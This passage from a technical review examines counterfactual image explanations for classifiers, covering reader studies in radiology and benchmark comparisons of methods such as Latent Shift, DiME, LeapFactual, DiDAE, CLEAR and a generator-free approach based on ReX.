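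The averages combine two opposite effects. Body colour was informative mainly for animals whose legs were in an ambiguous position, so the grid contained many blue and red animals of both types. Participants who expected a relevant attribute to separate the two types perfectly usually missed the role of colour. In the counterfactual images, a single animal's colour changed with the score, which made the link much easier to find.

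The background changed slightly in the edited images, by 0.045 on a scale on which body colour changed by 0.440 and leg position by 0.662. Of the 21 participants who reported noticing a change, 12 concluded that the background mattered. Their conclusion was understandable, because an explanation that consists of changes can lead people to treat every change as meaningful. They were also partly right, since changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's predictions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, though in no consistent direction.

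Sixt and colleagues excluded 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group but only 9 of the 80 in the grid group, which may have favoured the counterfactual images. If the edited images confused more people, removing the most confused would have raised that group's score.

The result on the background raises a concern about Latent Shift, which uses an ordinary autoencoder. An autoencoder with entangled features is likely to make larger unrelated changes than the invertible network did, and on an X-ray no one knows in advance which changes to ignore.

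### Predicting the classifier's answer

The most favourable results come from a study with people who had almost no medical training. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained an AlexNet-type network to detect pneumonia from X-rays, with a test accuracy of 91.7%. They then trained a CycleGAN with an extra penalty for edits that failed to change the classifier's decision. On the test images, 94.7% of the edits changed the decision, compared with 37.8% without the penalty.

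One study included data from 118 people, each of whom used one of three explanations: counterfactual images, LIME, or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels. Every participant saw 12 X-rays. For each one, they moved a slider that blended the original into the edited image or the heat map, then predicted whether the classifier would report pneumonia. The 12 cases contained equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so a participant who gave the correct diagnosis every time would have matched the classifier on half of them.

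The counterfactual group predicted the answers much more accurately than both other groups, by about one and a half standard deviations. It also gave better descriptions when asked what the classifier paid attention to. People in this group more often named the cloudiness of the lungs, the correct answer, while people with heat maps often named organs or regions, including the abdomen and the armpits.

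Part of the advantage comes from the task. An edit nearly always moves towards the opposite class, so participants who saw the lungs get cloudier as the slider moved could infer that the classifier had labelled the original healthy, even if they didn't understand why. The heat maps didn't help in this way because they tend to mark the same parts of the lung for both classes. The better descriptions are stronger evidence of understanding, but pneumonia is well suited to edited images because it changes the texture of the lung, which a heat map cannot show. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge this and do not expect the same advantage for every kind of finding.

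Like the 2021 reader study, this one had no group without explanations. Every group also saw the classifier's actual answer after each image, so the study can't show how much participants would have learned from those answers alone.

### Reader studies in 2025 and 2026

Recent reader studies have examined the counterfactual images more than the classifier. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), five ophthalmologists sorted photographs of the retina into healthy eyes and eyes with diabetic retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They were correct 81% of the time on 20 real photographs and 78% of the time on 20 counterfactual ones made with a diffusion model (p = 0.6). With only 200 answers, the study cannot rule out a substantial drop in performance on the counterfactuals.

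This test shows whether an edit looks like disease to a doctor. But an edit that accurately explained a flawed classifier, for example by changing only the camera's colour tint, would score badly.

*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) had radiologists rate the realism of mammograms from which a diffusion model had removed lesions. Both the edited and the real mammograms often received a 2 or 3 out of 5, so a middling score for an edit means little unless it is compared with scores for real images. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) asked radiologists whether StyleGAN edits of chest X-rays were clinically relevant. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026) used counterfactual X-rays for teaching. Participants saw a patient's real X-ray and chose between two generated versions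 of it, each with a different condition.

None of these four studies had readers decide whether to accept a classifier's prediction, so the small 2021 study is still the most direct evidence of how Latent Shift affects that decision.

### Overconfidence

The 2021 reader study and the pneumonia study appear to conflict on user confidence. In the first, Cohen and colleagues worried that readers trusted wrong predictions too readily. In the second, Mertes and colleagues found that counterfactual images raised participants' confidence only when they were right, and suggested that this confidence was justified.

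The two groups were confident about different things. Participants in the pneumonia study had to guess the classifier's output, so correctly predicting that it would wrongly report pneumonia counted as a right answer. The radiologists in the 2021 study already knew the output and had to judge whether it was true of the patient. A counterfactual image provides plenty of information about the classifier but none about the patient beyond what the original X-ray shows. It can expose an error only if the reader recognises that the changing feature is the wrong one, as with the port.

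The task only partly explains these results. Sixt and colleagues also asked participants about the classifier, but counterfactual images had no clear overall advantage. They compared the counterfactuals with a sorted grid of images, which is harder to beat because it lets people check their ideas against many examples. The other studies compared edited images with heat maps or with nothing. Radiologists would quite possibly learn as much from a page of X-rays sorted by score, which needs no autoencoder, but none of these studies tested this with radiologists.

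People also tend to assume that a classifier reasons as they do. In 23 of the answers about decisions without an explanation, the residents in Singla and colleagues' study said they understood the decision because it was correct, or assumed the system had measured the heart as they would. Mertes and colleagues saw the same tendency in a pilot study, so they asked participants for their own diagnosis separately from the classifier's. A video of a shrinking heart confirms what a radiologist already expects, so it may raise confidence even if the radiologist learns little from it.

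Users can also come to trust a classifier more without understanding it. In the pneumonia study, people who used LIME trusted the classifier about as much as those who saw counterfactual images, although they were much worse at predicting its answers. Sixt and colleagues found in their pilot studies that people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Doctors are also susceptible to this. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about other kinds of explanation, including boxes drawn on the image and written reports. Across the explanations tested, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses. They preferred a box combined with a report, but preferring that format does not protect them if the report is wrong.

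Studies that count greater trust as a success can therefore mislead. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34, which is more encouraging, but some of those comparisons introduced the AI's prediction and its explanation together. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included gradient maps, but the prediction alone might have produced most of that gain.

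## Benchmarks against other ways of generating counterfactual images

Reader studies are slow and need experts, so researchers mostly compare counterfactual methods by automatic scores, usually on celebrity portraits. The papers introducing DiME (2022), LeapFactual (2025) and four methods from 2026 (perceptual geodesics, DiDAE, C-VCE and CLEAR) all report such comparisons, but none tests Latent Shift, so their scores can't rank it. They do show what happens when one of its three parts is replaced: the autoencoder that generates the image, the gradient that sets the direction, or the rule that limits the change.

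### Generators trained with the classifier's outputs

Progressive Exaggeration and StylEx both replace the general-purpose autoencoder with a generator that has learned from the classifier.

In Progressive Exaggeration, Singla and colleagues train an encoder and a generator together. The encoder compresses the image, and the generator produces a new image from the compressed version and a requested classifier score. Training has three goals: a discriminator should classify the generated image as real, the classifier should give it the requested score, and requesting the original score should return the original image. To explain a prediction, the user keeps the compressed image fixed and raises or lowers the requested score in steps. This requires no gradient steps, because the generator has already learned to produce an image for each score.

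As in the audits by Lang and colleagues, StylEx tries the generator's controls one at a time and keeps those that change the classifier's output most. It doesn't follow a gradient either.

Progressive Exaggeration can add features that the classifier doesn't use, because its discriminator compares each generated image with real images that have about the requested classifier score. If pacemakers are common among high-scoring X-rays, the discriminator will favour images with pacemakers when a high score is requested, whether or not the classifier responds to them. DeGrave and colleagues changed the training for this reason before their melanoma audit.

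### DiME and the diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced the autoencoder with a diffusion model that had never seen the classifier or any labels. Their method, DiME, edits a photograph as follows:

1. Add noise up to step 60 of 200, which leaves the coarse layout of the face intact.
2. Finish the denoising without guidance, to get a clean image that an ordinary classifier can score.
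3. Compute how this clean image should change to raise the target label's score while staying perceptually close to the original.
4. Return to the noisy image, remove one step of noise and shift the result in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the image is clean. If the label hasn't changed, start again with more weight on the classifier.

Finishing the denoising at every step takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 runs of the network for one explanation, consistent with the approximately 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report.

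Backpropagating through all those runs would need too much memory, so they use a shortcut. A noisy image z is a mixture of the clean image x and random noise ε:

z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

With ε fixed, x changes by 1/√α for each unit of change in z. DiME therefore divides the pixel gradient by √α and uses it directly. DiME's gradient doesn't pass through the generator, as Latent Shift's does, so only the remaining denoising steps can filter out meaningless noise. That may be one reason so few of its successful edits also worked on a retrained copy of the classifier in the tests with planted biases.

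DiME's success depended on computing the classifier's gradient on clean images. On a small validation set, DiME changed 97.9% of predictions, while a version that computed the gradient on noisy images changed 19.7%. Adding and removing noise without guidance changed 8.6%, so diffusion methods have a counterpart to the reconstruction gap.

### What the scores measure

Benchmarks usually score three properties. The first is the flip rate, the share of attempts in which the classifier's label changes to the target.

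Researchers measure how close a counterfactual image is to the original in several ways. The simplest is the average pixel difference. LPIPS instead compares the two images in the feature layers of a neural network. For faces, researchers also report how often a face-recognition network still matches the edited face to the original. Another measure for faces is the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC), which is the average number of attributes, such as eyeglasses or a beard, for which a separate classifier gives different predictions on the two images.

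For realism, the standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes a set of edited images and a set of real ones through a fixed network, then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Lower is better. The FID describes a whole set of images, so it can't identify a bad edit.

Jeanneret and colleagues reported these scores for a DenseNet-121 that detects smiling in 128×128-pixel CelebA portraits. They took the results for xGEM+ (a version of xGEMs), Progressive Exaggeration and DiVE from the DiVE paper. DiVE searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder for several different counterfactuals.

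| Method | FID | Faces still matched | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGEM+ | 66.9 | 91.2% | not reported |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 85.3% | not reported |
| DiVE, as published | 29.4 | 97.3% | not reported |
| DiVE, 100 steps | 36.8 | 73.4% | 4.63 |
| DiME | 3.17 | 98.3% | 3.72 |

When scores cover only successful edits, a method that succeeds only on easy images can look better than one that also handles hard ones. The two DiVE rows illustrate this problem. The published version flipped only 44.6% of predictions, and its other scores covered only those successes. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiVE for 100 steps, the flip rate rose to 92.0%, but the share of faces that still matched the originals fell by 24 percentage points.

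### Directions that don't come from the classifier's gradient

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary image generator but replaces the gradient with a learned flow. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to give each point a velocity, so that a cloud of random points gradually turns into a cloud of data points, in this case the latent representations of images. The network also receives the label that the classifier predicted for each image.

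Running the flow backwards under the current label removes what is typical of that label and keeps the rest, such as a person's handwriting style. Running it forwards under the target label adds what is typical of the target. LeapFactual does a little of each, decodes the result, runs the classifier on it and repeats until the predicted label changes.

Cao and colleagues compared LeapFactual with two other methods on Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a small fully connected classifier that was 96.58% accurate. The classifier gave LeapFactual's edited images the requested label in 98.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the latent space of the same autoencoder and 94.2% for a generator conditioned on the classifier's output. LeapFactual also changed the area of the digit less, with a relative error of 0.17, compared with 0.25 and 0.26 for the other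 two methods. They attribute the gradient search's poor result to vanishing gradients, which also make Latent Shift's useful range depend on the classifier's confidence.

Because LeapFactual doesn't need the classifier's gradient, it can explain a classifier that returns only labels, or even a human annotator. But the flow also gets no information about the classifier beyond those labels. If two classifiers labeled every training image alike, but one used the shape of the digit and the other a mark in the corner, they would produce the same flow, and only the point at which the edit stops could differ.

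DiDAE, from Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, also avoids the classifier's gradient. A frozen general-purpose network such as CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions, compresses the image into a representation z, and a diffusion model stores the remaining detail as noise. A dictionary splits z into components, which ideally correspond to features such as hair colour or makeup. Bender and Morik then fit a linear approximation w·z to the classifier's output and move along one component v until the approximate score has the same size but the opposite sign:

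z′ = z − (2 · w·z / w·v) · v

Suppose w·z is 3. DiDAE's edit moves by −4 along a component with w·v = 1.5, and by −600 along one with w·v = 0.01, which hardly affects the score. Latent Shift instead moves furthest along whatever affects the score most. In DiDAE, every component with any influence can flip the approximate score, so a flip is little evidence of a component's importance unless the user also looks at how far the edit moved. Very large movements can also leave the region where the decoder produces good images, which Bender and Morik suspect happens occasionally.

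One benchmark compared DiDAE with three other methods on a ResNet-18 that detects blond hair and had learned from biased training data to rely on gender. As in the earlier tests with planted biases, an edit counted as successful only if it also worked on a second classifier. DiDAE succeeded in 42.0% of attempts, compared with 26.5% for ACE, 20.0% for DiME and 92.0% for SCE. DiDAE produced about 12 images per second, while SCE took 50 seconds per image. Retraining the classifier on DiDAE's edited images removed 20.4% of its errors, compared with 23.4% for SCE's, so SCE's much higher success rate brought little extra benefit.

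DiDAE's results on the synthetic Square images are less informative because Bender and Morik gave it an encoder trained to output the brightness of the background, which was the planted bias. One of DiDAE's editing controls therefore already matched the bias it was supposed to find.

### Limits on how the image may change

Latent Shift limits an edit only by how far the score has moved and, for CT scans, by the total pixel change. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* replaces these limits with a distance measure meant to follow human perception. The measure comes from a robust network, one trained to resist adversarial examples, whose features respond less to imperceptible noise.

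The search starts with a path through latent space from the original image to a real example of the target class, such as from a cat to a particular dog. It first bends the path so that the robust network's features change as little as possible from one point to the next. Then it lets the endpoint move and pulls it back towards the original, while a second term keeps the endpoint in the target class. The result is the closest dog the search can find along a smooth path.

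The benchmark used animal photographs, a StyleGAN2 generator and classifiers based on VGG-19. One competing method repeats plain gradient steps in latent space, which makes it the most similar to Latent Shift. It flipped 92% of predictions, close to the geodesic method's 95%. Its FID was 23.5, compared with 8.3 for the geodesic method. A version of the FID that uses a robust network gave 46.7 and 9.1, respectively.

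The researchers calculated some of the distances with a different robust network from the one that guided the edits, which makes the test fairer. But both networks are biased towards the same kind of change. An ordinary classifier may depend on fine textures that robust networks ignore. If it does, a search that avoids those textures will flip the prediction some other way, and the resulting image will look better but won't show the classifier's actual reason.

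Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, restrict both the direction and the area of the edit. CLEAR uses the classifier's gradient, but inside a flow-matching model that turns a partly noised latent representation back into a realistic one in 20 steps. At each step the flow has a velocity v, and the gradient gives a push u towards the target label. If the two conflict, CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it, and weakens only the parallel part:

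u′ = u⊥ + (1 − β) · u∥

β rises from 0 to 1 as the conflict gets stronger. On average, CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of the conflicting part, so the classifier still had most of its influence. Adding the whole push raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47, and removing all of the conflicting part lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%.

To limit the edited area, CLEAR computes a Grad-CAM map for the target label and keeps the highest-scoring pixels (the top 5% for smiling). It retains the largest connected patch, widens it slightly and finally pastes the original photograph back everywhere else. This removes the autoencoder's errors outside the patch, but it also restricts changes to one connected region. If a classifier used both the mouth and a copyright tag in the corner, CLEAR could not show both.

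The table shows part of Zeng and colleagues' comparison on a DenseNet-121 that detects smiling in CelebA-HQ portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. RCSB, MaskDiME and ECED also confine the edit to a region. LDCE keeps only the parts of the classifier's gradient that agree with the diffusion model's representation of the target class, and TiME uses a text-to-image model. The last column gives a measure that Jeanneret and colleagues proposed, which is explained after the table.

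| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Attributes changed | Correlation Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 1.82 |
| ACE (ℓ₁ version) | 95.0% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 2.61 |
| TiME | 97.1% | 10.98 | 23.8 | 2.97 | 2.32 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 3.04 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 3.22 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 2.67 |
| LDCE (text version) | not reported | 13.6 | 25.8 | 2.44 | 1.68 |
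| ECED | not reported | 7.56 | 24.9 | 1.32 | 5.08 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 2.28 |

CLEAR has the lowest FID, about an eighth of DiME's. Part of that advantage probably comes from the pasted pixels. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that ordinary FID often misses flaws in counterfactual images because these images are so similar to the originals. The sFID is meant to correct for this by splitting the images into subsets before comparing them. CLEAR also has the lowest sFID, but DiME's is only 1.6 times as high.

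The ranking also depends on the images. When Zeng and colleagues tested edits between sorrel horses and zebras on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, DiME flipped none of the predictions. CLEAR flipped 99.9% and RCSB 94.7%, but RCSB had a much lower FID (8.0 against 24.3).

### When exposing a bias lowers the score

Most benchmarks treat a low number of changed attributes as good. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that this can give the better explanation a lower score. For example, if a smile classifier also relies on several other attributes, a method that edits only the mouth scores better than one that changes all of those attributes, even though only the second shows the user the spurious correlations.

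They proposed the Correlation Difference as a replacement. For an edit that targets attribute q, it adds up over all other attributes a:

CD = Σₐ |c(q, a) − c′(q, a)|

Here c(q, a) is the correlation between the two labels in the dataset, and c′(q, a) is the correlation between the changes the edits produce. If smiling and high cheekbones have a label correlation of 0.6 and the edits never change the cheekbones, this pair adds 0.6 to the total, where lower is better. If the two change together with a correlation of 0.5, the pair adds only 0.1.

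By this measure, DiME's advantage over DiVE nearly disappeared in 2022 (2.30 against 2.36), although DiME changed about one fewer attribute per face. The conflict between the two measures is clearer in the CLEAR benchmark. Across the nine methods for which Zeng and colleagues report both, those that changed fewer attributes tended to have a worse Correlation Difference. The rank correlation works out at about −0.6 for smiling and −0.7 for age.

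The Correlation Difference is also flawed because its target comes from the labels, not the classifier. In the face audit by Cohen and colleagues, for example, the big-nose edits would score worse for leaving the male score unchanged, because the labels for the two attributes are correlated. A generator that reproduced every correlation in the dataset would score well without using the classifier.

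The count of changed attributes also depends on a second classifier, which may report higher cheekbones simply because the person is now smiling.

### What a class looks like and what a classifier uses

An edit can change a classifier's label by altering the features the classifier uses, or by turning the image into a convincing member of the other class, which most classifiers will recognise. In the second case, the flip rate and realism may be excellent, but the edit mostly shows what the other class looks like rather than which features the classifier uses.

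C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, relies heavily on labels. Its diffusion model has a middle layer of named attributes, such as smiling or young, trained on portraits labelled by people. To add a smile, the user switches that attribute from 0 to 1 and the model denoises the image with the new setting. The gradient of an external classifier only determines which areas may change, and the new content in those areas comes from the labelled portraits.

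For smiles in CelebA images, C-VCE was compared only with L-DVCE, a latent diffusion method that follows the classifier's gradient. C-VCE changed the pixels less (0.0156 against 0.0227) but flipped fewer predictions (97.9% against 99.8%). A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's.

The two methods differed much more when Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women. L-DVCE flipped the beard prediction in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%. They explain that C-VCE suppresses the edit because bearded women are rare in the training data, and they note visible artefacts in L-DVCE's images. C-VCE's behaviour is sensible for someone who wants a natural portrait, but its nearly unchanged images are close to useless to an auditor because they can't show whether the beard classifier responds to facial hair on a woman's face. C-VCE also removed makeup when asked to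 make a person male, following the correlation in the data. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier used makeup, but the edit would be no evidence for that.

LeapFactual lies between the two kinds because its labels come from the classifier. An optional step moves it closer to describing the class. After the prediction has changed, this step keeps adding features of the target class to move the image past the classifier's boundary and, ideally, past the true boundary between classes. Cao and colleagues call the results "reliable" counterfactuals.

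In a test on photographs of galaxies, a classifier trained on a fifth of the data reached an accuracy of 81.1%. Adding ordinary LeapFactual edits to its training set, labelled with their target class, lowered this to 79.7%, while adding the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. The gain suggests that the extra step used to make the reliable edits adds real features of each class that the weak classifier had not fully learned. Those features make the edits better training examples but worse evidence of how the weak classifier reached its predictions. The ordinary edits, made at that classifier's own boundary, better explain its predictions, including its mistakes.

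Researchers could adapt the weight-resetting test for attribution maps by rerunning a counterfactual method on a second classifier that assigns similar labels using different features. If the edited images stay the same, they describe the class rather than the classifier's reasoning.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026) proposes to avoid these problems by not using a generative model. It objects to GANs and diffusion models mainly because they explain one black box with another.

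The method first builds a library from images that the classifier labels as diseased. For each image, a program called ReX covers different parts with a neutral value and records which combinations leave the prediction unchanged. It uses these results to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to predict disease.

To explain why a new image received a healthy label, the method finds the most similar diseased image in the library and takes the brightness values of its important pixels. It then places a small rectangle on the new image, at the position of those pixels or wherever a clinician chooses, and shifts the brightness of each pixel inside it towards the nearest of those values. If the label doesn't change, it shifts the brightness further, then tries a larger rectangle. When the label changes, it smooths the rectangle's edges and returns the image.

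The tests used 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. The MRI classifier was based on ResNet-50 and the skin classifier on VGG. The researchers report that their images changed the predictions and stayed closer to the originals than images from generative methods did. This closeness is partly a result of the search procedure, which starts with small changes in a small area and stops as soon as the prediction changes.

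The procedure is useful for an audit because it gives the same answer every time, needs no further training, and lets a clinician test whether changing one particular spot is enough to alter the diagnosis. It can also reveal that a meaningless grey patch changes the prediction from "no tumour" to "tumour", a failure that a good generator might hide by drawing a plausible tumour instead.

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) criticises smallest-change counterfactuals for producing implausible images, and argues that a patient's scan should be compared with a believable image of what it should look like. Such a comparison is easier for a doctor to read, but it depends on how the generator represents a healthy scan.

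Some outside influence also remains without the generator. ReX identifies which pixels matter by covering the others with a fixed value, usually zero, and Poolpol and colleagues found that this kind of masking can distort tests of attribution maps. The method then discards the arrangement of the important pixels and keeps only a sorted list of their brightness values. It can make a patch of brain as bright as a tumour, but it can't redraw an outline, so it could not show a heart growing or shrinking as the cardiomegaly score changes.
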